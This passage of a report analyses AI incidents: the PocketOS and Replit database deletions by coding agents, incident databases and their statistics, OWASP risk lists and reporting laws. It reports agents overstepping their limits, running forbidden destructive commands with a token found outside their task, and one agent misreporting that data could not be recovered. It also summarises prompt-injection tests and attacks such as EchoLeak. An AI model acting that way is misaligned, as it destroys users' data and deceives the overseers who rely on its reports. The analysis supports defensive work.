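The new separation also has limits. Replit's current documentation page *Development and production* warns that an app may use a different database if the developer has added a connection to one. A team with such a connection would itself need to protect that database.

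### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, as the company's founder, Jer Crane, recounted in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

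Crane describes the following sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It found that some login details did not match and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
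4. It used the token to send Railway a deletion request. Railway's system carried out the request immediately, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held live data, and its backups disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

Both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer clients no longer had accounts with PocketOS, although the payment service was still billing them. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover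 the data.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's own blog, that Railway recovered all of the customer's data. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the token and the immediate deletion but disputes two other claims. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one that a developer can restrict to a single project and environment. Abdelwahab also says that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups.

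Railway still bears some responsibility despite these corrections. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with too much power. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, which made them less useful in an emergency.

Both the general failure and this particular way of causing it had already been reported. Seven weeks earlier, NewMaxx (2026) had shared a report, in *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots*, of another coding agent destroying two and a half years of a developer's records along with the saved copies. On 13 April, a Railway customer sent the same deletion command for the wrong volume and lost production data. When antjanlaban (2026) asked for help in *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied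 that deletions made through the company's website could be undone for 48 hours, but that deletion by this command was immediate and permanent.

Railway had therefore foreseen that customers would delete things by mistake. It had guarded against this on its website but not in the interface that programs use. A control drawing like the online shop's would show both routes to the same deletion.

Railway's chief executive told Crane that the company had tests for this kind of event. The tests Abdelwahab describes are for Railway's own assistant, which shows the user any destructive change for review. Cursor's agent never went through that assistant, so the assistant could have passed every test without making PocketOS any safer. Cursor advertised protections against commands that could destroy a production environment, but Crane does not explain why they failed to stop this one.

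Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, and delays deletion of the backups too. It announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) and gave this incident as the reason.

| Case | When the failure mode was first documented | Tests before launch | Safeguard that was missing or failed | Who bore the loss | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
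| Air Canada, November 2022 | Unclear, because the type of chatbot is unknown | No evidence of any | Comparison of the chatbot's answers with the fare policy | Moffatt, until the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 | The airline noted the error so that it could update the chatbot |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | December 2022, in research on language models | Automated tests, safety tests, staff conversations and a small user trial | A launch test for sycophancy; managers also discounted testers' doubts | ChatGPT users, to an unknown extent | OpenAI withdrew the update and promised new launch tests |
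| Replit, July 2025 | 2023, as excessive agency in OWASP's list | Unknown | A freeze that software enforced; separate live data | Lemkin, mainly in time | Replit separated the databases and planned a chat-only mode |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 2023 for excessive agency; March 2026 for the loss of a database and its saved copies together | Railway tested its own assistant; tests of outside agents are unknown | A narrow token; a delay on deletions by programs | PocketOS and the car rental firms | Railway added a 48-hour delay for programs |

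### Were the two deletions the same problem?

The PocketOS deletion came nine months after the Replit deletion made headlines. The approval steps failed in almost the same way in both cases, but the permissions and the problems with the backups were different.

Replit's agent reached the live data through the product's ordinary set-up. Lemkin had asked it to build an app around that database, and the platform did not yet separate experiments from live use. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, and its agent was working there when it reached the live data with a token that nobody had given it for the job. Replit's main remedy, separating experiments from live use, would therefore not have protected PocketOS. PocketOS needed a token that could only manage web domains, or a place to keep the token where the agent couldn't read it.

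The backups also had different faults. Replit's rollback worked, but the agent told Lemkin that it would not. At Railway, the ordinary backups were on the same volume as the data they were meant to protect, and the customer could not see the off-site copies. In both cases the owner believed the data was lost, but it had survived. An application team can avoid this by restoring a backup before launch and recording the steps, so that it does not have to rely on an agent's answer or a host's status page in an emergency.

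The two cases are most alike in how they handled approval. Lemkin's freeze and Crane's project rules were both text that the model was supposed to follow, and nothing outside the model stopped either deletion when it did not comply. Crane drew the same conclusion about PocketOS and argued, much as Doshi and colleagues did for their calendar assistant, that the system receiving a command has to enforce the limit.

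Crane proposed that a destructive command should require approval that an agent cannot give itself, for example by text message. Railway chose a 48-hour delay instead. A delay suits the many automated scripts that legitimately send deletion commands with no one on hand to approve them, but it only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes because the whole business had stopped. A team that lost an archive it opens once a month would probably notice too late, so Crane's approval step would protect it better.

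Each remedy applied only at the company that adopted it. Replit's separate databases did not protect people who hosted their data elsewhere, and Railway's customers had to wait for Railway to make its own change.

### A wrong address for a fireworks company

SafeWork NSW, the safety regulator in New South Wales, seized $80,000 worth of imported fireworks from Inland Fireworks, a business in Parkes. The company wanted to challenge the seizure and asked ChatGPT how to apply to the state's Industrial Relations Commission. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), the chatbot gave it an email address that did not exist. The company sent its application there a day before the deadline and received no notice that delivery had failed.

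Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to accept the application or extend the deadline, and said the case showed the risk of relying on a chatbot without sufficient checking. The company lost the stock and faces an estimated bill of more than $100,000 for destroying it.

Moffatt had relied on a chatbot that the airline provided, and the tribunal made the airline pay. Inland Fireworks used a general chatbot, with no application team between the company and OpenAI. Nobody who knew the commission's procedures had chosen the chatbot's documents or checked its answers. If the commission had offered its own filing assistant, its staff could have stored the correct address and made the software copy it word for word. Without such a team, the company's only safeguard was to look up the address on the commission's website and ask whether the application had arrived.

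### Hindsight bias and the limits of a case

Crane called the deletion "inevitable". That judgment is easy to accept because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning of it. Readers know that the data was deleted, so certain details stand out: a powerful token lay in a stray file, the host deleted data on request, and the backups were in the same place as the data.

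The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. Volunteers read about a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff first told some groups how the war had supposedly ended, giving each group a different ending. Each of these groups tended to rate the ending it had heard as more likely than people who had heard none did. The effect persisted when Fischhoff asked volunteers to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

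A forum discussion among Railway's customers shows how the bias can mislead a team. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked what the company would do, and someone replied that people "should be fine" if they did not leave a key in a random file. This reply makes the accident look like one person's obvious mistake and leaves out the earlier customer who had lost data through the same command without any stray key.

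The best protection against hindsight bias is a record from before the event. The evidence is strong in Railway's case because the company had already built the 48-hour delay into its website and warned in its technical documentation that the command deleted data permanently. The evidence is weaker in OpenAI's case. Testers raised doubts before launch, but the public knows of them only from a review that OpenAI wrote afterwards, and a feeling that a model is "slightly off" is not a prediction of sycophancy. Lemkin complained about ignored freezes the day after the deletion, so the deletion may have influenced his complaint.

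The agents' own explanations deserve even less weight. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Cursor's listed the rules it had broken, which Crane presented as a confession. When asked why it did something, a language model will generate a plausible answer, whether or not that answer describes the actual cause. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could recover the data. Logs of the commands an agent ran are much better evidence. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume appears in both Crane's account and Railway's.

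A well-documented case can show how a failure happened and which barrier was missing, but not how often such failures happen. Nobody has published how many coding agents had access to a live database in April 2026 without damaging it, and the cases that become public are not a representative sample of failures. The customer who lost data on 13 April got a single reply on a support forum, while Crane's loss through the same command eleven days later became international news.

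A case also cannot prove that better planning would have prevented the event. A sycophancy test might have caught the problem with OpenAI's update, but the company would have had to choose a pass mark without knowing what would happen after release, and the managers who overruled their testers might also have overruled a borderline score. The 48-hour delay would have let Crane undo the deletion that afternoon, before the rental firms opened on Saturday, but it would not have stopped Cursor's agent from taking PocketOS offline.

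## Collections of incidents and what their numbers mean

Public collections of incidents are a good place for a team to find failures it had not thought of, and several now hold hundreds or thousands of entries. Like single cases, though, they give little idea of how often those failures happen.

### Two databases with very different totals

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to send in news articles, court filings and other public documents, and its editors decide whether each one describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, but they do not investigate whether the allegation is true.

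Near harm has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, editors count a near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, they usually don't, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The incident at Acme, where a supervisor caught a wrong answer about rental cars, could be counted or not, depending on whether reading transcripts was part of the system's design. Editors also normally leave out errors that nobody relied on, demonstrations with no victim and routine outages. A team whose safeguards caught every invented policy would therefore add nothing to the database, and other teams could not learn from its close calls.

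The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using the OECD's narrower definition of an incident. They then merge groups that seem to describe the same thing.

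*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two collections. At the time, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The definitions cannot explain the gap in incident counts, because the OECD excludes near harms from its incidents and should therefore have fewer.

Collection methods explain more of the difference between the OECD monitor's count and the AIID's. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit that makes news a year later is likely to enter as a separate event. AIID editors attach later coverage to the existing record. The OECD monitor also picks up articles about general trends. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIID had 5,499 reports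 on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four per incident. Those figures come from a tracker at MIT. MIT produces the tracker by running a language model over the AIID's reports, so it is not a third source.

Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and trend articles. The AIID, a smaller database, had 12 matches, but six of them were individual cases, twice as many as in the OECD monitor.

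The OECD uses its incident data more cautiously than someone reading only the totals might. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which the data can measure.

### What never reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harmful event and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Losses multiply across the stages, so if half of the events reaching each stage passed it, only one in 64 would appear in the database.

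The real fractions are unknown and differ from one kind of harm to another. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media has a good chance of being included, especially if it is in English. If the online shop's assistant gave the wrong returns deadline and hundreds of customers each lost $10, probably none of them would contact a journalist. The habits of a few people also affect what gets included, since 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the AIID's submissions.

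Comparing companies by their number of entries is also risky. Atherton and McGregor point out that a high count may reflect a company's wide range of products or how editors once applied a label.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General databases often lack details that a team building an agent needs, such as what triggered the failure and what the agent was able to do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection that includes them. The researchers who built it all work at Anaconda, which sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this is a conflict of interest in deciding what to collect and how to classify it. They plan a correction process independent of the company but had not started it when they froze the data in September 2026.

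The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with a source they could retrieve and a supporting quotation. A record can stand for one deleted database or for an attack with thousands of victims, so the number of records doesn't show how many people were harmed.

The registry separates realised harm, which a person or organisation suffered, from a demonstrated weakness. The Replit deletion counts as realised harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. Kumar and colleagues classed this as a demonstrated weakness, because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

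| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure, in which a finder reports a weakness so that the vendor can fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

These differences come largely from how each kind of event becomes public. People who disclose a weakness responsibly try to act before anyone gets hurt, so few of these cases should be harmful when disclosure works, and only two of the 199 were. A failure that involved no attacker and hurt nobody rarely makes the news, so the 87 harmful cases out of 92 do not mean that 95% of failures without an attacker cause harm. Nearly half of the 92 concern robots and other physical machines that do not run on generative models. The registry has 38 failures without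 an attacker in which a generative system itself took the harmful or risky action, and 34 of them were harmful.

Those systems make up the registry's main group of 336 records, of which 81, or 24%, involved realised harm. That share depends on what kinds of records are published and by whom, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent's failure does damage. Disclosures and demonstrations account for 242 of the records, and only three of those involved harm. Among the other 94, the share is 83%. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved harm. Without that site the overall share would be 31%, and without the ten largest sources it would be 40%, with no change in how agents behaved. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of times people ran such agents, which the registry does not have.

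The same problem affects the comparison between agents that need human approval and fully autonomous agents. In the main group, 8% of the records about agents that needed approval involved harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous agents. This gap is weaker evidence for approval steps than it appears, because only 25 records involve approval and 23 of those are disclosures or demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of records, they got 41% with approval and 45% for full autonomy. Even that comparison rests on very few cases with approval. The registry is also not enough to determine how well other safeguards work, because the sources for 390 records do not report whether a safeguard held.

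The classifications also depend heavily on one person, who made or settled the first set of labels. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see those labels, so the researchers have no measure of how often two people working independently would agree.

A better use of the registry is to look for gaps in a set of tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a public test suite that combines 17 user tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in what a tool returns to the agent. The researchers matched the cases to three of the registry's 12 types of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. They found no case that resembles a failure without an attacker.

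InjecAgent is designed to test prompt injection, so not covering other failures limits what a pass means but isn't a flaw in the suite. The shop's refund assistant could pass all 1,054 cases and still refund a customer twice because the order record was a day old. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing for such failures by varying the workload, stored data, permissions and error recovery, without any hostile text.

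### Failures that harm children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used public collections to study harm to children. It covered 1,331 reported incidents in which AI played a material part and at least one affected person was under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, which relies on the news, so the results also depend on what the news covers.

The researchers labeled each incident with one main failure mode, the one most directly connected to the harm. After a pilot, two people classified each incident separately and then resolved their disagreements. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their initial agreement about failure modes was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the researchers call their findings on failure modes provisional.

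| Family of failures | Incidents | Largest groups within it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and design | 779 | Unsuitable for the setting, 398; breach of rules, 227; encouraging over-reliance or seeming human, 146 |
| Misuse | 297 | Malicious use, 228 |
| Model behaviour | 196 | General unreliability, 128; fabrication, 47 |
| Privacy | 59 | Leaks of private data |

Snap's chatbot My AI is an example of a system unsuited to its setting. It discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

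The coders had most trouble telling unsuitable settings from broken rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within a single family, so the family totals are probably more reliable than the counts for categories within each family. Fabrication was the main failure in fewer than 4% of the incidents, but this doesn't show that it rarely harms children, because a chatbot teaching a child a false fact seldom makes the news.

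Three cases in the study show why no single safeguard would be enough. In one, from 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nude images. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so protections for its users could not help them. The decisive safeguard would have been a limit, set by the provider, on what the image generator would produce.

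In 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a persona on the chatbot service Character.AI. A filter that judges one message at a time can miss this kind of danger because each reply may follow the rules on its own. Jiao and colleagues consider the design of the interaction the decisive safeguard. They recommend assessing whole conversations, giving guardians some visibility and requiring the service to escalate signs of a crisis.

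In the last case, from 2025, an image-recognition weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response, though the institution using the detector could have required it. The researchers still classified the incident as unreliable model behaviour, because each incident could have only one main failure mode. Their counts therefore omit some of the organisational failures that the study set out to find.

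The study supports checking the product and its setting as well as the model. However, it does not establish the contrast in its title, because the researchers did not record which safety tests the systems had passed.

### Records from inside a service

Companies have much fuller records of their own failures but seldom publish them. An exception is *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), written by Microsoft employees about a Microsoft service that runs models and returns the answers. It uses the service's alerts, logs and internal reviews to examine all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. Because the study did not depend on press reports of outages, its percentages describe the service itself, at least for those three months.

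The software that runs the models caused 94 of the 156 incidents, most often because requests timed out or the machines ran short of resources. Infrastructure faults caused 31, wrong model settings caused 25, and operational mistakes, such as badly set alerts, caused six. Automatic monitoring caught 115 incidents before customers reported them. In May, a quarter of the incidents took about 49 hours or longer to bring under control.

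An application team should therefore plan for a provider's outage to last a weekend. All but six of the recorded incidents affected a single endpoint, the address to which an application sends its requests, so switching to another endpoint could often keep a product running. Ranganathan and colleagues report one case in which switching improved the service.

Internal records can also miss failures that produce no error code. A web service returns a status code for each request. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, and 500 means the server failed. The study lists all 156 incidents under error codes. A fault that returned 200 with the wrong content might never have triggered an alert.

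In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) document two faults of this kind in gateways, which pass an application's requests to several model providers. They found one while running simulated conversations. The gateway kept the conversation histories in one shared store, where simultaneous requests could overwrite or mix them. With five conversations at once, a measure of continuity was close to perfect. With 100, it fell to about 28% because the model was receiving pieces of other conversations, although every request returned HTTP 200, the status code for success.

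A public bug report described the other fault. When a model called two tools at once, a gateway gave both calls the same number, so the receiving software joined their contents into one unreadable instruction. The error appeared only on the next turn and led developers to look for a network problem.

Pandey and Singh's catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent failures, and the mixed-up conversations occurred in their own test set-up. It therefore cannot support their general conclusion that the most severe failures in these systems are silent. It is still useful for designing a test. Before launch, the shop's team could run 100 conversations at once, each about a different order, and check that no order number appears in the wrong conversation.

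### The same count at different exposures

Exposure is the number of uses in which a failure could have occurred. Ranganathan and colleagues knew how many requests one Microsoft customer had sent, so they could calculate a true failure rate for it. Timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March, after engineers changed how the service handled long requests. The researchers chose this customer as an illustration and report similar improvements for others.

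Public collections lack that information. Mengesha and colleagues identify three quantities that a raw count mixes together, which can be written as

recorded failures = exposure × failures per use × share of failures recorded

Suppose three shops each recorded 12 wrong refunds last year. Shops A and B check every refund, while Shop C checks a random 5%.

| Shop | Refund conversations | Share of failures recorded | Recorded failures | Estimated failures | Estimated rate |
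|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 100% | 12 | 12 | 1 in 500 |
| B | 240,000 | 100% | 12 | 12 | 1 in 20,000 |
| C | 240,000 | 5% | 12 | 240 | 1 in 1,000 |

Shop A's assistant fails 40 times as often as Shop B's, although their failure counts are the same. Shop C's figures match Shop B's except for the number of refunds it checks. The failure rate also depends on the choice of exposure. If Shop A divided its 12 failures by all its conversations, including thousands about opening hours, its rate would be much lower, but its refunds would be no safer.

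Mengesha and colleagues attempted this calculation for American conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that figure to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot and got about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

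By these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two to 12 over the same period, so the database alone could give the false impression that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

The direction of the change is more credible than the percentages. OpenAI ran its tests on especially challenging conversations, so bad responses were probably less common in ordinary use. The researchers also had to assume that other companies' chatbots performed like ChatGPT. They calculated a 59% probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the trends were too weak to classify.

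### What aviation learns without rates

Incident reports can improve safety even when nobody can calculate rates from them, as aviation has found since the 1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report unsafe situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is voluntary and confidential. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, funds the system, and NASA runs it. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the FAA decided that reporting would work better if the reports went to an independent body with no power to punish. The FAA also offers people who report limited protection from penalties. One condition, listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, is that they report within ten days.

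Close calls are valuable because they are more common than accidents, and NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* adds that the crews survive and are usually willing to explain what happened. The system now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. Analysts remove anything that could identify the sender and look for hazards that someone could fix. They have sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations with the authority to act. An alert can be useful even when the error rate is unknown. For example, if three crews misread the same runway sign, the airport can replace it without knowing how many crews read it correctly.

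The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, as NASA warns. In 2023, reports were on course to exceed 100,000, 52% more than in 2020. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* quotes NASA as welcoming the increase. In a separate programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation said safety might have improved but cautioned that employees might simply be reporting less (AIN, 2025). The industry measures safety with figures that account for exposure, such as the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 that the AI Incident Database cites.

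*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes similar uses for reports about AI, including finding new risks and evaluating safeguards, and counts near misses as incidents. An application team can start with reports from its own staff. The shop could let phone agents report the assistant's mistakes without blame, including those caught by a safeguard, which the AIID would leave out. The team could use each report to add a row to its failure analysis or a test to its release conditions. It should base the occurrence score in that analysis on its own counts of failures and refund conversations, since no public database can supply either.

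## How incidents have changed products, checklists and law

Railway cited the PocketOS deletion as its reason for delaying deletions by programs, and Replit began separating databases within days of Lemkin's loss. Such examples are easy to find, but it is harder to tell how typical they are and whether these changes prevent the same failure at other companies.

### What companies announce after an incident

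*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines published responses to AI incidents of every kind, not only those involving language models. The researchers took 9,705 entries from three collections: 7,027 from the OECD monitor, 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, and 1,478 from AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies. For each entry, a language model read one news article and listed any actions taken in response to the incident. It found a response in about 71% of the articles, and the researchers classified 6,893 entries.

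They started from a scheme that MIT had built out of 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. It covers governance, technical security, day-to-day operations and transparency. Many of the reported responses did not fit, so the researchers added four groups:

- Corrective and restrictive actions, such as switching off a feature.
- Legal and regulatory actions, such as a court order.
- Financial and market measures, such as compensation.
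- Avoidance and denial.

Between 76.9% and 80.5% of the classified entries contained at least one of the nine subcategories that the researchers added. Seven of these subcategories make up the four new groups, and the other two, incident investigation and training or support, extend MIT's original groups. The share for the four new groups alone may therefore be lower.

The high share suggests that published advice on AI risk leaves out much of what happens in public after a failure. It doesn't show which responses work, because the study counts promises as well as completed repairs. The study counted nine separate actions in one article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, including the removal of more than 50 channels and a statement that YouTube acts quickly when it finds inappropriate content.

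A second model compared 375 of the extracted statements with their articles and rated 86.7% as faithful. Most of the unfaithful statements left out the article's hedging or attribution. This matters more here than in most studies, because "the company says it has fixed the fault" can become "the company fixed the fault".

The method also misses slow responses because it uses only the first article linked to each entry. Railway announced its delay a week after the deletion, and the tribunal ruled against Air Canada more than a year after Moffatt's conversation. Companies also make many repairs without announcing them, while lawsuits and fines tend to make the news, so the counts probably understate engineering work compared with legal action and public statements.

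Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm by withholding information that regulators, courts and the public need. This follows from the theory behind STPA, in which accidents happen when a controller lacks accurate feedback. But some denials are legitimate corrections, such as Railway's statement about the scope of its tokens. The number of entries under avoidance and denial is therefore a poor measure of how often companies evade responsibility.

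### How OWASP's checklist has changed

Companies can use a checklist to learn from incidents they weren't involved in. OWASP published the first edition of its list of risks for language model applications in August 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, and has revised it twice since. The table shows each risk's rank in the three editions, with a dash where an edition had no separate entry for it.

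| Risk | What it covers | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that changes what the model does | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of private data | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | Too much power to act | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Flawed models, data or software from outside | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data or the model | 3 | 4 | 5 |
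| Unbounded consumption (2023: denial of service) | Requests that run up costs or stop the service | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: overreliance) | Credible false statements | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | Users extracting text meant only for the model | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the index used to search documents | – | 8 | 9 |
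| Improper output handling | Other software trusting the model's output unchecked | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | Weak checks in add-on tools | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | Copying the model itself | 10 | – | – |

Incidents were only one reason for the changes in the 2025 edition. OWASP (2024) cited "recent incidents" when it added system prompt leakage, but named none in its announcement. It added the entry on document search because members had asked for guidance, and expanded excessive agency because more companies were building agents.

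The influence of incidents is clearer in the misinformation entry. OWASP's earlier *LLM09* used invented scenarios to warn about overreliance, such as a developer installing a software package that the model made up. Its replacement, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, cites real incidents, including those involving Air Canada's chatbot and court cases fabricated by ChatGPT. OWASP presents the airline's chatbot as an example of a language model producing false statements, although the tribunal never learned what kind of chatbot it was.

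For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP checked its experts' opinions against incident data for the first time. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that there had not been enough data for earlier editions. The project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. Practitioners' votes still counted for three-quarters of each ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one year of noisy data to outweigh the votes.

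Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, ranking similarly in the practitioner vote and the incident records. The two rankings differed most on misinformation. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident records, and the combined score moved it up two places. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten based on incidents alone.

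OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to stop these attacks and so few successful ones reach a public database. That may be true, but a low count could also mean that victims don't notice the attacks, or that databases file them under their results, such as data leaks. Telling these explanations apart would require figures on how many attacks were attempted and how many succeeded. Without those figures, the incident data isn't evidence for or against the top ranking.

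The ranking by incidents also depends on how many records OWASP takes from each kind of database. A flaw in a software package clearly belongs in a vulnerability database, while a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund is more likely to appear in a database of harms.

### OWASP's list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. According to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), its editors designed the entries explicitly to respond to risks that incidents had revealed. Six of the ten entries have a named example, such as EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

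Kumar and colleagues classed the Copilot case as a demonstrated weakness rather than realised harm, so Sotiropoulos and colleagues are only partly right to call these risks "not theoretical". A demonstration still helps a team plan its defences.

The Replit deletion appears under "rogue agents", an entry about misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. That description fits the agent's false reports, but it fits the deletion less well, because the agent could delete live data only because the platform gave it access. A team that blames a rogue agent might invest in detecting deception when it first needs to separate its databases.

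Another entry in OWASP's list, on identity and privilege abuse, covers leaked credentials that let agents act far beyond their intended scope. Four months after OWASP published it, a coding agent found a stray token and deleted PocketOS's data. The case shows that publishing a risk is not enough to stop it, but not that the list failed, because nobody has reported whether the companies involved knew of the entry.

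Kumar and colleagues tested the list's coverage by matching it to their registry, and all 451 records about software agents fitted at least one entry. However, the entries are broad and overlap, and the researchers wrote some of the matching rules themselves. The test shows that a team can match almost any agent failure to the list after it happens, which is much easier than using the list to predict one.

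### Who has to report an incident

Voluntary collections of incident reports depend on someone choosing to publish. The European Union and California have made some reports compulsory, but mainly for companies that train the largest models or sell AI for sensitive uses.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act uses "provider" differently from the rest of this report, to mean the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. So an application team can be a provider even if it built its system on someone else's model. High-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

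| Duty | Who must report | What they must report | To whom, and how quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | National authorities, normally within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases |
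| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

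The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice that accompanied draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the date for Article 73, but in July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. A system already on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt from the requirements unless its provider substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

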